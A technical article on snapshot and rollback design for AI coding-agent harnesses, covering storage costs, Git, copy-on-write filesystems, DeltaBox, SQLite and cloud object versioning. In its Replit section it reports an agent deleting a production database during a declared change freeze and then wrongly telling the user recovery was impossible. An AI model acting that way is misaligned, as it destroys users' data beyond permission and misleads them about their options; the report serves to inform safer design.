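The harness can also save each item only before its first change after a restore point. With one restore point at the start of the example session, captures would fall from 60 to at most five, one for each target. The user could return to the start of the session but not to a point between two edits. If a colleague changed the PostgreSQL row between two of the agent's writes, the single saved copy would not include the colleague's change. This method doesn't reduce the number of captures in a bulk job that changes each record once.

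The harness doesn't need to save prior state before calls that only read data. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, a Git tool that shows staged changes and a database tool that runs read queries left all measured state unchanged. An MCP server can mark a tool as read-only, but the harness should rely on that label only if the server is trusted.

A tool's name is often not enough to determine whether a call needs a capture. Command execution was the most common kind of tool call in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, and the same shell tool can list a directory or delete it. A harness can skip captures for a short list of safe commands and treat everything else as a possible write.

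## Limiting storage when large files are copied

A full before-image takes as much space as the file it copies, however small the edit. In the example session, the agent makes 20 small edits to a 2 GB SQLite file, so copying the file before each edit uses 40 GB. At 500 MB/s, each copy takes 4 s, and all 20 take 80 s. Copying the file ahead of time, during inference, could hide that delay but would not save space.

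### Estimating long-term storage

Storage grows until the harness deletes old copies as fast as it makes new ones. From then on it stays at about:

```
storage = captures per day × bytes per capture × days kept
```

If the session runs once a day and the harness keeps each copy of the database for 7 days, the copies need 280 GB (20 × 2 GB × 7). Keeping them for 30 days takes 1.2 TB. An 8 KB configuration file copied 20 times a day needs only 4.8 MB for 30 days, so one or two large files usually account for nearly all the storage.

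A builder with a fixed amount of disk space can divide it by the daily volume of copies to find how many days of copies it will hold. At 40 GB a day, 100 GB holds two and a half days. Saving the database only once per session would leave fewer restore points, but it would reduce the daily total to 2 GB, so the same space would hold 50 days.

### Storing only the changed parts

A harness can keep one full copy and, for every other version, store only the bytes that differ. If each edit changes four 4 KB pages of the database, each difference takes about 16 KB, plus a record of where the bytes belong. All 20 before-images then fit in little more than 2 GB.

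Another method is to split the file into chunks, hash each chunk and store each distinct chunk once. Each version of the file is then an ordered list of hashes. The database splits into 2,000 chunks of 1 MB. If the four changed pages fall in four different chunks, each before-image after the first adds 4 MB, and all 20 take up just under 2.1 GB. This is more space than storing byte differences would take, but different files or projects can share the same chunk.

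Fixed-size chunks work well when a program overwrites data in place, as SQLite mostly does, but not when someone inserts a line near the start of a text file, because the insertion shifts the rest of the file and changes every later chunk. Content-defined chunking avoids this by choosing chunk boundaries from the data. The program slides a small window along the file, computes a hash at each position (a rolling hash), and ends a chunk wherever the hash meets a set condition. After an insertion, later boundaries fall at the same places in the text as before, so only the nearby chunks change. The backup program restic splits file data with a rolling hash, according to other readers in *Data model*, an LWN thread that pabs started in 2026.

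| Method | One session | One session a day, kept 7 days | What a restore needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 40 GB | 280 GB | One copy |
| Byte differences | About 2 GB | About 2 GB | A full copy and every difference between it and the chosen version |
| 1 MB chunks | Up to 2.1 GB | Up to 2.6 GB | Every chunk on the version's list |

Neither of the methods that store less necessarily saves time. The harness still has to read all 2 GB to find a few changed pages, which takes 4 s at 500 MB/s, unless something else tracks the changes, as a copy-on-write filesystem does.

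Differences also make a restore slower and more fragile. If version 20 is a full copy and each earlier version is a difference from the next one, restoring version 1 means applying 19 differences in turn. If the difference for version 10 is damaged, versions 1 to 10 are lost. The harness can limit the damage by storing a new full copy every so often, which takes another 2 GB each time. Many versions may share a chunk, so losing that chunk can damage them all, even though chunks don't form a chain. With separate full copies, a damaged copy affects only one version.

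### How Git stores changed files

Kilo Code, Docker Agent and Hermes keep their snapshots in Git, which stores both full copies and differences. Git first saves each changed file as a complete compressed object, identified by a hash of its contents, so identical files share one object. Changing a single byte creates another complete object.

In an example from Git's *Packfiles*, adding one line to the end of a 22 KB source file makes Git store a second complete object. Each object takes up about 7 KB after compression. A change in a large directory also makes Git store the whole list of entries again, as pabs recalls.

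Git computes differences later, when it packs many objects into a single file. In the example, packing reduced the repository's objects from about 15 KB to 7 KB. Git kept the newer version of the source file whole and replaced the older one with a 9-byte difference, because people most often need the latest version. A before-image is an older version, so restoring it takes the extra work of applying differences. By default, a chain can contain up to 50 differences. According to the Git manual, very long chains slow down reading, and every object that a difference depends on must be in the same pack.

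Packing may start much later than a builder expects. According to Git, automatic packing begins at roughly 6,700 loose (unpacked) objects, or when there are more than 50 packs. An agent that edits a 400 MB file 20 times creates 20 large objects and a handful of small ones, so up to 8 GB could accumulate while the repository is still thousands of objects short of the limit. Git's everyday commands check these limits, but a harness that adds objects through lower-level commands may need to run the `git gc` clean-up command itself.

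When packing, Git doesn't compute differences for files larger than a setting called `core.bigFileThreshold`, according to its manual for version 2.53.0 (February 2026). The default is 512 MiB (about 537 MB), according to Git's *core doc*, a 2022 patch to the settings documentation. The 2 GB database is well above that, so Git would store all 20 versions whole. Even if compression halved their size, they would need 20 GB. An older edition of the Git documentation describes the extra disk use as slight, which seems wrong for a huge file that changes by a few kilobytes at a time.

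The limit also depends on the software. JGit's *config options* lists a default of 50 MiB for this version of Git, which is written in Java. GitLab, which hosts Git repositories, proposed a lower limit for its own servers because computing differences between huge files uses a lot of memory and processing time.

Git doesn't split large files into shared chunks either. Git's *large-object-promisors*, a design document for storing big files on separate servers, leaves chunking to other projects. GitLab's *Pluggable object databases in Git* lists content-defined chunking as something a replaceable storage layer could allow.

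### Compressed and encrypted files

Storing only differences or changed chunks saves space only if most of the bytes stay the same between versions. In a compressed file, how each part is encoded usually depends on what came before it, so a small change near the start can alter almost everything after it. Encryption can be worse, because many programs add a fresh random value each time they encrypt, so saving a document twice without editing it produces two completely different files. These encrypted files also look random, so compressing them saves almost nothing.

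Scherer (2014), in *git server option bigfilethreshold*, describes a server that used large amounts of memory to look for differences in compressed archives, though the search made them no smaller. After he set `bigfilethreshold` to 1 byte, effectively turning the search off, copying the repository took a fraction of the time.

However, a low threshold is a poor choice for text. When Scherer (2021) restored the 512 MB threshold for a Linux kernel repository and repacked it, the repository shrank from 9.1 GB to 1.9 GB. Git can also skip differences for chosen file types, so a harness can exclude archives and videos and still save space on large text files.

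If the harness can read the data before compression or encryption, it should compute the differences or chunks first, then compress or encrypt each piece. Some formats compress or encrypt each block separately, so a small edit changes only a few blocks and chunking can still save space.

### Retention periods and size caps

When sharing doesn't save enough, the harness has to keep fewer copies or leave some files out. A size cap is appealing because a small number of files take up most of the space. The *large-object-promisors* document cites statistics from GitLab repositories in which files over 1 MB, often in binary formats, used more than 75% of the disk space.

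The agent programs Hermes (Nous Research, *Checkpoints and /rollback*) and LibreFang (LibreFang, *Checkpoint Manager*) set these limits differently. LibreFang saves files to a separate Git repository before its two file-editing tools run.

| Limit | Hermes | LibreFang |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots on by default | No | Yes |
| Largest file | 10 MB | 50 KB |
| Snapshots per project | 20 | None stated |
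| Total storage | 500 MB | None stated |
| Retention | 7 days after last use of the project | None stated |
| Largest directory | 50,000 files | None stated |
| Ignore list | Includes downloaded packages and build output | Fixed, with no custom rules |
| If a snapshot fails | The write goes ahead | The write goes ahead |

Users can change the Hermes limits in a configuration file, and the limits interact. With one snapshot per turn, a session of 30 turns that change the same project loses its first ten restore points. If a 10 MB file barely compresses and changes every turn, its 20 saved versions can take up 200 MB. Three projects with such a file would exceed the 500 MB total. Hermes then deletes the oldest snapshot from each project in turn, always leaving at least one.

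The 7-day period applies to whole projects, so an active project can keep snapshots older than that. A user who leaves a project alone for two weeks may find all its snapshots gone. If Hermes can't find the project's directory, which might be on an unplugged drive, the automatic clean-up leaves the snapshots in place.

LibreFang's 50 KB limit excludes many ordinary files. At 40 characters a line, a source file reaches that limit after about 1,250 lines. Its fixed ignore list includes directories named `build`, `dist` and `env`, so LibreFang also skips hand-written scripts in a `build` directory.

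Dropping a snapshot in Git only removes a reference, so it doesn't free space immediately. Objects that nothing else refers to become unreachable, and by default `git gc` deletes them only once they are more than two weeks old. Hermes removes the references straight away and then runs `git gc` in the background with no waiting period. According to Git's documentation, this can corrupt a repository if another process is writing to it, so Hermes uses a lock to prevent the two from running at the same time.

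### When a snapshot leaves out a large file

Size caps and ignore lists can cause a failure that nobody notices until a restore. Suppose the harness skips files over 10 MB, and an agent renames a column in the 2 GB database and updates the application's code to match. When the user later restores the snapshot, the code goes back to the old column name but the database keeps the new one. The application stops working, and by then it is too late to copy the old database.

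When LibreFang skips a file because of its size, the omission is easy to miss. LibreFang logs it only as a debug message, which many programs hide by default, and still makes the edit.

Skipping large files can also cause a restore to delete them. Many restores delete files that are absent from the snapshot, on the assumption that the agent created them. If a log file grows from 9 MB to 11 MB during a session and passes the size limit, later snapshots leave it out, and a restore could delete it. The harness therefore has to distinguish files that did not exist at the time of the snapshot from files it skipped.

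The remedy is to save a record of every omission with the snapshot:

```
path:     data/customers.db
size:     2 GB
reason:   over the 10 MB limit
decision: user allowed the write without a copy
```

If the agent is about to change a file on this list, the harness should either block the write or ask the user first. It can let the user make the copy anyway (2 GB and about 4 s), continue without being able to undo the change, or cancel. Asking only once per file per session keeps the questions from becoming routine. When no one is available to answer, the harness should block the write unless someone has approved that file in advance.

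This check works when the harness can identify the target. It often can't identify the target of a shell command, so it should compare the size and modification time of each omitted file before and after the command. A program can change a file's contents while leaving both values the same. A hash would catch that, but hashing the database takes another 4 s. The comparison comes too late to save the old data, but the user at least learns that a restore will be incomplete.

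Hermes can't capture the files in Git repositories inside a project, so it labels the affected snapshots in its list. It refuses a full restore of these snapshots before changing any files, but the user can still restore unrelated files one at a time. The Nous Research documentation doesn't describe a similar label for files over the size limit.

### Secrets and personal data in old copies

A before-image preserves everything in the old file, including anything the user wanted to remove. If a user asks the agent to delete a password from a configuration file, the harness first copies the file with the password still in it. The agent then removes the password from the live file, but anyone who can read the snapshot store can still find it.

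The password can outlast its snapshot too. A newly unreachable object may stay in a Git repository for two weeks. Git also logs earlier branch positions in the reflog, which is on by default in repositories with a working directory. Reflog entries last 90 days by default, or 30 days if they refer to commits no longer part of the branch. As long as an entry refers to an old snapshot, `git gc` keeps the snapshot's files.

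For a password, the safest response is to replace it with a new one, because every old copy then becomes useless. Personal data can't be replaced like that. If a customer asks a company to erase their records, the company has to remove them from the before-images as well. In a Git-based store, this takes several steps:

1. Stop the agent and every other program that writes to the store.
2. Find all the snapshots that contain the data and remove the references to them. If later snapshots are commits built on earlier ones, this means rewriting the later ones too.
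3. Clear the reflog with `git reflog expire --expire=now --all`.
4. Run `git gc --prune=now` to delete the unreachable objects without the usual waiting period.

These steps don't affect backups or other copies of the store. Deleting the entire store is simpler, and Hermes has a command for it (`hermes checkpoints clear`), but every project then loses its restore points. A harness could instead encrypt each customer's before-images with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to erase them. This would take more storage, because identical data belonging to two customers would no longer share chunks.

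Leaving sensitive files out of snapshots keeps them out of the store, but then the agent's edits to those files can't be undone. If the harness copies them, the copies need access rules at least as strict as those on the originals. Hermes puts the snapshots of all its projects in one shared store, so a person or program with access to it can read files from every project.

Restoring can also bring deleted data back. If a company erases a customer's records on Monday and restores Sunday's snapshot on Tuesday, the records return to the live system. The company needs to keep a list of erasures outside the snapshots so that it can repeat them after every restore. The list should identify records by an internal number, because a list of names and addresses would preserve data the customer asked to have erased.

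## Capturing files cheaply with copy-on-write filesystems

A copy-on-write filesystem handles every write, so it doesn't have to search a file for changes as chunking does. It keeps the old blocks when a program changes a file, so capturing a file of any size takes a fraction of a second. Later writes can take more work, though, and the old blocks occupy disk space until someone deletes the capture.

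### Writing new blocks elsewhere: ZFS and Btrfs

ZFS and Btrfs are filesystems that store everything in trees, with data blocks at the bottom and blocks of pointers above them. In a blog post about its storage system, Replit, a company that runs a coding platform with an AI agent, outlines what Btrfs does when a program changes part of a file:

1. It writes the new data to free space and leaves the old block where it is.
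2. It writes new copies of the pointer blocks that lead to the data, because the data now has a different address.
3. It updates the superblock, a small record at a fixed position on the disk, to point to the new tree.
4. It deletes the old blocks once nothing needs them.

A snapshot keeps the root of the old tree, so the old blocks stay in use and step 4 skips them. The storage project Vitastor (2023) describes a variant with a counter for each block. Taking a snapshot adds one to every counter, and overwriting a block subtracts one from the old version's counter. The system deletes any version that nothing refers to any more.

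On ZFS, the first command below takes a snapshot of the filesystem `tank/app`, and the second restores one file from it:

```
zfs snapshot tank/app@before-17
cp /tank/app/.zfs/snapshot/before-17/customers.db /tank/app/
```

The hidden `.zfs/snapshot` directory contains every snapshot in read-only form, according to Debian's *zfsconcepts* manual page. Using `zfs rollback` instead returns the whole filesystem to the snapshot, so it also removes later changes by other people or programs. It requires deleting any newer snapshots first.

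If the application's code and its database are in separate ZFS filesystems under the same parent, one recursive snapshot can cover both. Oracle's *Overview of ZFS Snapshots* explains that ZFS takes either all the snapshots in such a group at the same moment or none.

### Copying each old block before an overwrite: classic LVM

LVM, Linux's volume manager, sits below the filesystem and divides physical disks into virtual ones. Its classic snapshots leave the live data in place and reserve a separate area for old blocks. The first time a program overwrites a block after the snapshot, LVM reads the old block, copies it to the reserved area and only then writes the new data. Lenovo's *Overview of snapshot storage* describes the same sequence for the company's storage systems. The first overwrite of a block therefore takes one read and two writes, but later writes to that block require no extra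 reads or writes.

Each classic LVM snapshot has its own reserved area, so the amount of copying grows with the number of snapshots. If the harness takes a snapshot before each of 20 edits, the last edit triggers 20 copies of the same old block. LVM's newer thin snapshots share one pool of blocks, which avoids the repeated copies.

People call both the ZFS and the LVM approach copy-on-write, but only LVM copies the old block. Vitastor also calls the ZFS approach "redirect-write".

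### Cloning a single file

A reflink is a copy of one file that initially shares all its blocks with the original. When a program changes either file, the filesystem stores new blocks for that file only. XFS, Btrfs and recent versions of ZFS support reflinks:

```
cp --reflink=always customers.db before-17.db
```

A harness that already backs up individual files can use `cp --reflink=always` in place of an ordinary copy, provided the backup is on the same filesystem as the original. Newer versions of `cp` try to clone by default, but they fall back to an ordinary copy if they can't. With `--reflink=always`, the command fails instead, so the harness can detect the problem before starting a 2 GB copy that takes 4 s.

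According to Debian, ZFS also can't clone a block if it is not yet on disk, if it is encrypted, or if the source and destination use different record sizes. Most versions of Linux don't allow cloning between two ZFS filesystems, even on the same disk.

### Stacking overlay layers

An overlay filesystem presents several directories as one. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes a writable upper layer over one or more lower layers, which the overlay never changes. A program that opens a file gets the version in the highest layer that has one. If the program deletes a file stored in a lower layer, the overlay hides it with a marker (a whiteout) in the upper layer.

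A harness can capture the state of a layered filesystem by making the upper layer read-only and putting an empty one on top. To restore that state, it removes the newer layers. Sprites, a sandbox service, restores a saved state by replacing the writable overlay and restarting the environment, so a process the user started by hand does not return.

The overlay's main weakness is large files. When a program opens a file in the lower layer for writing, the overlay first copies the entire file to the upper layer, a step called copy-up. According to Brown, this happens even if the program then changes nothing. By default, changing a file's owner or permissions also triggers it. The first edit to the 2 GB database in each new layer therefore copies the whole database.

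### What 20 edits to a 2 GB file retain

Suppose each of the 20 edits changes one 4 KB page in a different part of the database, and the harness captures the state before each edit:

| Method | What one edit costs | Old data kept after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | Nothing extra, but each capture copies 2 GB | 40 GB |
| ZFS, Btrfs or a reflink, 4 KB blocks | One 4 KB block, written elsewhere | 80 KB |
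| ZFS, 128 KB records | Rewriting a whole 128 KB record | 2.6 MB |
| Classic LVM, 4 KB chunks | Copying one old chunk per snapshot | 840 KB |
| Ordinary overlay, new layer per edit | Copying all 2 GB | 40 GB |

ZFS stores data in blocks called records, which have a default maximum size of 128 KB. A smaller record size suits a database better, but changing the setting affects only files created afterward. The figures leave out metadata, although every edit on ZFS or Btrfs also replaces pointer blocks, which can take more space than the data when the data blocks are only 4 KB. If each edit changes four scattered pages instead of one, the figures for ZFS, Btrfs, reflinks and LVM quadruple.

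Larger blocks retain much more data. Cortex's *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes* gives an upper limit of 320 MiB for 20 changed chunks in a sandbox system with 16 MiB chunks. That is about 4,000 times the 80 KB in the table, but still far less than 40 GB.

The savings also depend on programs changing files in place. SQLite's `VACUUM` command rebuilds a database to remove unused space and can rewrite almost every page. If the agent runs it once, the latest snapshot may keep nearly 2 GB of old data. Many text editors save a file by writing a complete new version, which shares no blocks with the old one.

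*DeltaBox* puts the time to take a Btrfs or LVM snapshot at 10–100 ms and the time to copy a directory at 100 ms to 10 s. At 100 ms each, 20 snapshots of the database's filesystem would take 2 s, compared with 80 s for 20 full copies.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says that disk snapshots on Amazon's EC2 servers usually took more than 30 minutes, and that it cut this to a couple of seconds by saving only the differences between disk blocks. Vercel stores each sandbox snapshot as a compressed copy of the disk, and reports that a quarter of restores at first took over 40 seconds. Parallel work and local caching brought that time below one second, so a full copy can be quick to restore with enough engineering.

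### DeltaBox: switching layers while the agent runs

An ordinary overlay fixes its list of layers when the system mounts it (makes it available to programs). Adding a layer requires unmounting the overlay, which fails while the agent has files open. Restarting the agent's worker process to close those files took 0.4 to 17 s in the DeltaBox paper's tests.

DeltaBox removes this obstacle with a modified overlay, DeltaFS, that can change its layers while programs are using it. It takes a snapshot while the agent waits for the model's next response:

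1. The worker process finishes its action and stops at a fixed point, so no file is half-written.
2. The process makes a frozen copy of itself, a template. The two share memory until one of them changes a page, so this is copy-on-write for memory.
3. DeltaFS makes the current upper layer read-only and puts an empty one above it.
4. DeltaBox adds the snapshot to its list of restore points. If a crash interrupts the earlier steps, the incomplete snapshot never appears there.

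CRIU, which Planarian also uses, saves the changed memory to disk in the background. To restore a snapshot, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches DeltaFS back to the recorded layers and makes a new process from the template. If it has deleted the template to save memory, it uses the CRIU copy instead.

Files that were already open still refer to the old layers after a switch. DeltaFS therefore numbers each switch and, whenever a program accesses a file, compares that number with the one stored for the file. If the numbers differ, it looks the file up again. Before a write, it moves the file to the current upper layer, so the agent can't alter a snapshot through a file it opened earlier.

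With layer switching alone, the first edit to a 2 GB file would still copy the whole file. DeltaBox avoids this by keeping the layers on XFS and using reflinks for the copy-up. The new layer gets a clone that shares the original file's blocks, and only the 4 KB blocks that change take up new space. On ext4, a common Linux filesystem without reflinks, DeltaBox has to copy the whole file.

The developers tested the system on tree search, in which an agent returns to earlier states to try other solutions. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software projects. Runs had 30 rounds and averaged 26.4 snapshots and 27.8 restores. Between snapshots, the filesystem changed by about 0.005% on average and process memory by 12.2%.

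| System | Snapshot | Restore | State management as a share of run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, self-hosted | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | 39–46% |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | 43–51% |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms, hidden under inference | 1.86 ms | 1–2% |

CubeSandbox is another sandbox system that saves whole virtual machines. DeltaBox takes 9.29 ms to restore from the CRIU copy, which is still far quicker than either alternative.

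Most of this gain comes from outside the filesystem. In E2B and CubeSandbox, files took at most 11% of the time for any snapshot or restore, and the virtual machine and its memory took nearly all the rest. A harness that only needs to restore files would therefore gain much less by replacing ordinary copy-on-write snapshots with DeltaBox.

Tree search also restores states far more often than a user who occasionally undoes a mistake. In the 306 s example session, 60 snapshots would add about 64 s at E2B's speed. At DeltaBox's speed, they would take 0.65 s in total and could run during inference. But few users would notice whether a single restore at the end took 2 ms or 425 ms.

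Disk writes improved less than restore times. When the developers replayed real agent edits, the data written per edit fell from 136 KiB to 27 KiB for files of 1–8 KiB, mainly because XFS writes less metadata than ext4. For files of 128–256 KiB, it fell from 320.5 KiB to 174 KiB, mainly because of reflinks. A 174 KiB write is still many times the size of one 4 KB block. Metadata accounts for part of the difference, and agents that rewrite whole files may account for more.

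The largest file in the write tests was 1 MiB, about 2,000 times smaller than the 2 GB example database. With reflinks, the number of bytes written for a 4 KiB overwrite stayed flat as files grew, which suggests that the method would also work for large files. But nobody has shown how it performs after many scattered edits to a database that size, and the developers didn't measure how much disk space old layers take up over a long session.

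The runs were also short, and the layer stack never exceeded 15 levels. Looking up a file takes longer as the stack grows, and the overlay allows at most 500 layers. Memory can run out before the stack reaches that limit: with no limit on templates, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. DeltaBox can delete old templates or skip the memory capture after commands that only read files. Such commands accounted for 77% of the snapshots in one test.

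DeltaBox restores files in the task's repository but not elsewhere in the virtual machine. If an agent edits a system setting in `/etc`, that change remains after a restore.

### A power-cut copy or a prepared copy

A snapshot of a running system usually matches what the disk would contain after a sudden power cut. It includes changes that programs had already handed to the filesystem, but not data they still held in their own memory. A program that can recover from a crash can usually recover from such a copy. But if a program without crash recovery saves a configuration file in two separate writes, a snapshot taken between them may contain the new port setting with the old mode setting.

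SQLite can recover from a copy made during a change, but only if the copy contains all the files it needs. In rollback mode, it needs the database and, during a change, its journal. In write-ahead log (WAL) mode, SQLite appends new versions of pages to a second file, `customers.db-wal`, and moves them into the main file later, so the copy needs both files. A ZFS or Btrfs snapshot captures both at the same moment if they are in the same filesystem. When SQLite opens the copy, it uses the journal to undo an unfinished change or reads completed changes from the log.

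A reflink covers only one file. If `customers.db` is in WAL mode and the harness clones it alone, the clone can miss committed changes that are still in the separate WAL file. In rollback mode, the clone may contain part of a change without the journal needed to undo it. Cloning the database and then its WAL or journal file is also risky, because another program may write between the two clones.

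The harness can prevent this by asking SQLite to block other writers during the copy. For a database in WAL mode:

```
mkdir before-17
sqlite3 -bail customers.db <<'EOF'
BEGIN IMMEDIATE;
.shell cp --reflink=always customers.db customers.db-wal before-17/
ROLLBACK;
EOF
sync before-17/* before-17
```

`BEGIN IMMEDIATE` takes SQLite's write lock, and `-bail` ends the script if another program already holds it. Because the script holds the lock while copying, the two clones capture the same state, with no half-finished transaction. `ROLLBACK` releases the lock without changing anything, and `sync` makes sure the copy is on disk before the agent writes. The harness should check that both files exist, because a failed `cp` doesn't stop the script. It should leave the copying to a separate program such as `cp` because, on Linux, a process that opens and closes the database file directly can accidentally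 release its own SQLite lock.

If the harness restores the old `customers.db` but leaves the newer `customers.db-wal` beside it, SQLite may apply the newer pages to the older file and corrupt the database. The safe order is to stop every program that uses the database, delete the current `customers.db-wal` and the shared-memory file `customers.db-shm`, and then restore the saved database and log together.

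SQLite's `.backup` command also produces a consistent copy while other programs use the database, but it copies all 2 GB.

Shutting PostgreSQL down cleanly before a snapshot mainly makes restoring faster. *Forking Postgres in 300ms*, a blog post by the vendor fn2, notes that a snapshot of a running server is safe to restore, but the restored database has to replay its log before it accepts connections. fn2 avoids this replay by shutting the server down cleanly first. A copy of its test database is then ready in 283 ms, and nine running databases together take up 454 MB because they share unchanged blocks. Shutting down is practical for a template that many sandboxes will reuse, but rarely for a live server before every tool call.

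### Full disks, broken snapshots and slow reads

Deleting a file frees no space while a snapshot still refers to it. If an agent deletes 5 GB of old build output to make room, but 20 snapshots still refer to those files, the files disappear from the directory and the disk stays as full as before. On ZFS, `zfs list -o space` shows how much space the snapshots hold.

Deleting one snapshot may free little space. Oracle distinguishes a snapshot's referenced space, which is everything it can restore, from its unique space, which no other snapshot or live file uses. Deleting the snapshot frees only the unique space. If 20 snapshots refer to the same 5 GB, each may have almost no unique space, and the user has to delete all 20 to recover the 5 GB. ZFS also prevents users from deleting a snapshot while a writable clone depends on it.

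On ZFS and Btrfs, snapshots and live files share the same space, so when it runs out, the agent's next write fails with a "no space left" error. Even deleting a file can fail, because the filesystem has to write new pointer blocks to record the deletion.

When a classic LVM snapshot's reserved area fills up, the snapshot becomes invalid, though the live disk keeps working. If the reserved area is 1 GB and the agent runs `VACUUM` on the 2 GB database, the snapshot can become invalid during the operation the user may want to undo, and the program running `VACUUM` gets no error. The `lvs` command shows how full each snapshot is, and a harness should check it before and after a large write. A reserved area slightly larger than the original volume can't overflow, but it uses as much disk space as a full copy.

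Reading a file can also become slower over time. ZFS and Btrfs write each changed block to a new place, so thousands of small edits scatter a database across the disk. This hardly matters on a solid-state drive, but a hard disk has to move its read head between the pieces. On Btrfs, defragmenting the file makes it contiguous again but breaks the sharing with its snapshots, so the 2 GB database could take up another 2 GB. Classic LVM avoids this fragmentation because it leaves the live blocks in place.

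Snapshots usually share a disk with the data they protect. Oracle notes that ZFS snapshots take their space from the same storage pool, and kldload, an unofficial ZFS guide, warns that if a pool fails, all its snapshots are lost too. Copying snapshots to another machine with `zfs send` guards against this and against an agent with administrator rights, which could delete a filesystem and its snapshots with one command.

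### Replit's snapshots and the July 2025 deletion

Replit previously saved a complete copy of a project's filesystem whenever a file changed. This used about half of the system's processor time, and loading a large project took minutes, so the company limited projects to 1 GiB. Its newer system allows more than 256 GiB.

The newer system gives each project a virtual disk formatted with Btrfs. Replit's servers divide the disk into 16 MiB blocks and keep them in cloud storage, along with a manifest that lists the blocks in use. When blocks change, the servers store the new versions under new names and write a new manifest. An older manifest is therefore a restore point for the whole disk, and copying a manifest creates a second project that shares every block with the first.

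Replit's engineers tested an early version by cutting network connections at random, which corrupted filesystems within seconds. The server had been saving the disk in the middle of Btrfs updates. It now saves the disk only after Btrfs has written its superblocks, which marks the end of an update. If the connection drops, the server discards anything newer than the last such point. This stopped the corruption in the tests, except in a case involving Btrfs's own snapshots, which Replit no longer needed. The saved filesystem is consistent, but an application that was busy at that moment still has to recover as it would after a power cut.

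To limit storage, Replit keeps fewer and fewer snapshots as they get older. A clean-up program scans all the manifests and deletes blocks that none of them lists. It has to allow for manifests created during the scan, or it could delete a block that a new restore point needs.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent ran the commands even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

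When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback would not work. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's documentation at the time said a rollback also reverted database changes. Lemkin tried it anyway and wrote the next day, in a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". A Replit spokesperson gave IT Brew the same account for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* and said that the agent now searches the documentation before answering such questions. It is more reliable for the harness to show the user the available restore points directly, without going through the model.

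The case is good evidence that a restore point can recover data even when the agent says recovery is impossible. It is weaker evidence for filesystem snapshots, because it is unclear whether the data came from a snapshot or from the database's own history. Brewster and Chávez's *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* describes versioned databases and filesystem copies as separate parts of Replit's protection for agents.

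After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced improvements to the rollback system, a planning mode in which the agent can't change code, and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation keeps an agent's experiments away from live customer data, but it also limits what a rollback restores. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now includes the database only if the user selects it, and it restores only the development database. The user has to restore a production database separately, to a chosen point in time.

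## Keeping earlier versions in object stores and databases

The 5 GB object in the example session is on a cloud provider's disks, so a filesystem snapshot can't capture it. An object store holds whole files, called objects, and with versioning on, it keeps the old object when an upload replaces it. The harness can then skip reading the old data, but it must still record which version to restore. Some databases also keep old data, but they differ in how much they restore at once.

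### Versioning in Amazon S3

S3 is Amazon's object store. Each object has a key (its name), and once versioning is on, S3 gives each new version an ID. Suppose the bucket `reports` contains `orders.csv` as version 111. AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* describes what happens next:

1. **Overwrite.** A program uploads a new `orders.csv`, which S3 stores as version 222. An ordinary read now returns 222, but a program can still read 111 by giving its ID.
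2. **Plain delete.** S3 adds a delete marker, which becomes the current version. An ordinary read returns a "not found" error, although 111 and 222 are both still in the bucket.
3. **Delete naming a version.** If a delete request gives the ID 222, S3 destroys that version and adds no marker.

A user can restore version 111 by copying it over the current one:

```
aws s3api copy-object --bucket reports --key orders.csv \
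  --copy-source "reports/orders.csv?versionId=111"
```

The copy gets a new ID and becomes the current version, and all earlier versions stay in the bucket. In the example, the copy takes up another 5 GB. A single copy request can handle at most 5 GB, so a larger object must be copied in several parts.

The other way is to destroy everything newer than version 111, including any delete marker, so that 111 becomes current again. This saves space, but nobody can undo it. A sample program in AWS's *Restoring previous versions* works this way. If a colleague uploaded a version after the agent's, the program destroys that version too. Copying is the safer default, although the S3 web console doesn't offer it.

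### What the harness still has to record

S3 versioning keeps whatever each upload replaces, so the saved version can't be stale, even if a colleague changed the object a moment earlier. Without versioning, the harness would have to copy the object before each rewrite. At 500 MB/s, copying a 5 GB object takes 10 s, so 20 copies take 200 s.

To find that version again, the harness needs the bucket, the key and the version ID. It should keep a record like this for every write:

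```
tool call:  17
bucket:     reports
key:        orders.csv
before:     111
after:      222
```

S3 returns the `after` ID in its reply to the upload. The harness can get the `before` ID by requesting the object's metadata just before the write, without transferring any of the 5 GB. If the object doesn't exist yet, the harness leaves `before` empty and restores the earlier state with a plain delete.

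A colleague could still upload a version between the metadata request and the agent's write. The harness can detect this by listing the object's versions afterward. An extra version between 111 and 222 is usually a colleague's, in which case the harness should record it as `before`. But it could also be the agent's own, because if S3's reply is lost and the harness repeats the upload, S3 stores the same data twice. The harness can check for this by comparing the extra version's hash with the hash of what the agent uploaded.

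If the harness crashes before saving its record, the old version is still in the bucket, and a person can look for it by date. This is an advantage over databases that return the old value only in their reply to the write.

The `after` ID also serves as an after-image. If it no longer matches the current version when the user asks for a restore, someone has changed the object since the agent's write, and the harness should ask before replacing it. A conditional write, which the store carries out only if a stated condition holds, can prevent another change from arriving between this check and the restore.

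### Differences in Google Cloud Storage and Azure

Google's and Microsoft's object stores follow the same general scheme, according to Google Cloud and Microsoft's *Blob versioning*. Microsoft calls an object a blob and a bucket a container.

| | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioning applies to | One bucket | One bucket | A whole storage account |
| Version identifier | A generated string | A generation number | A timestamp |
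| Plain delete | Adds a delete marker | Leaves only old versions | Leaves only old versions |
| Change to metadata alone | No new version for tags | No new version | New version |
| Storage charge | Every version in full | Every version in full | Unique blocks, under some conditions |

On Google Cloud, a delete request that includes the live object's generation number permanently deletes the object instead of keeping it as an old version. A harness that adds the number to make sure it deletes the right object can therefore lose the before-image.

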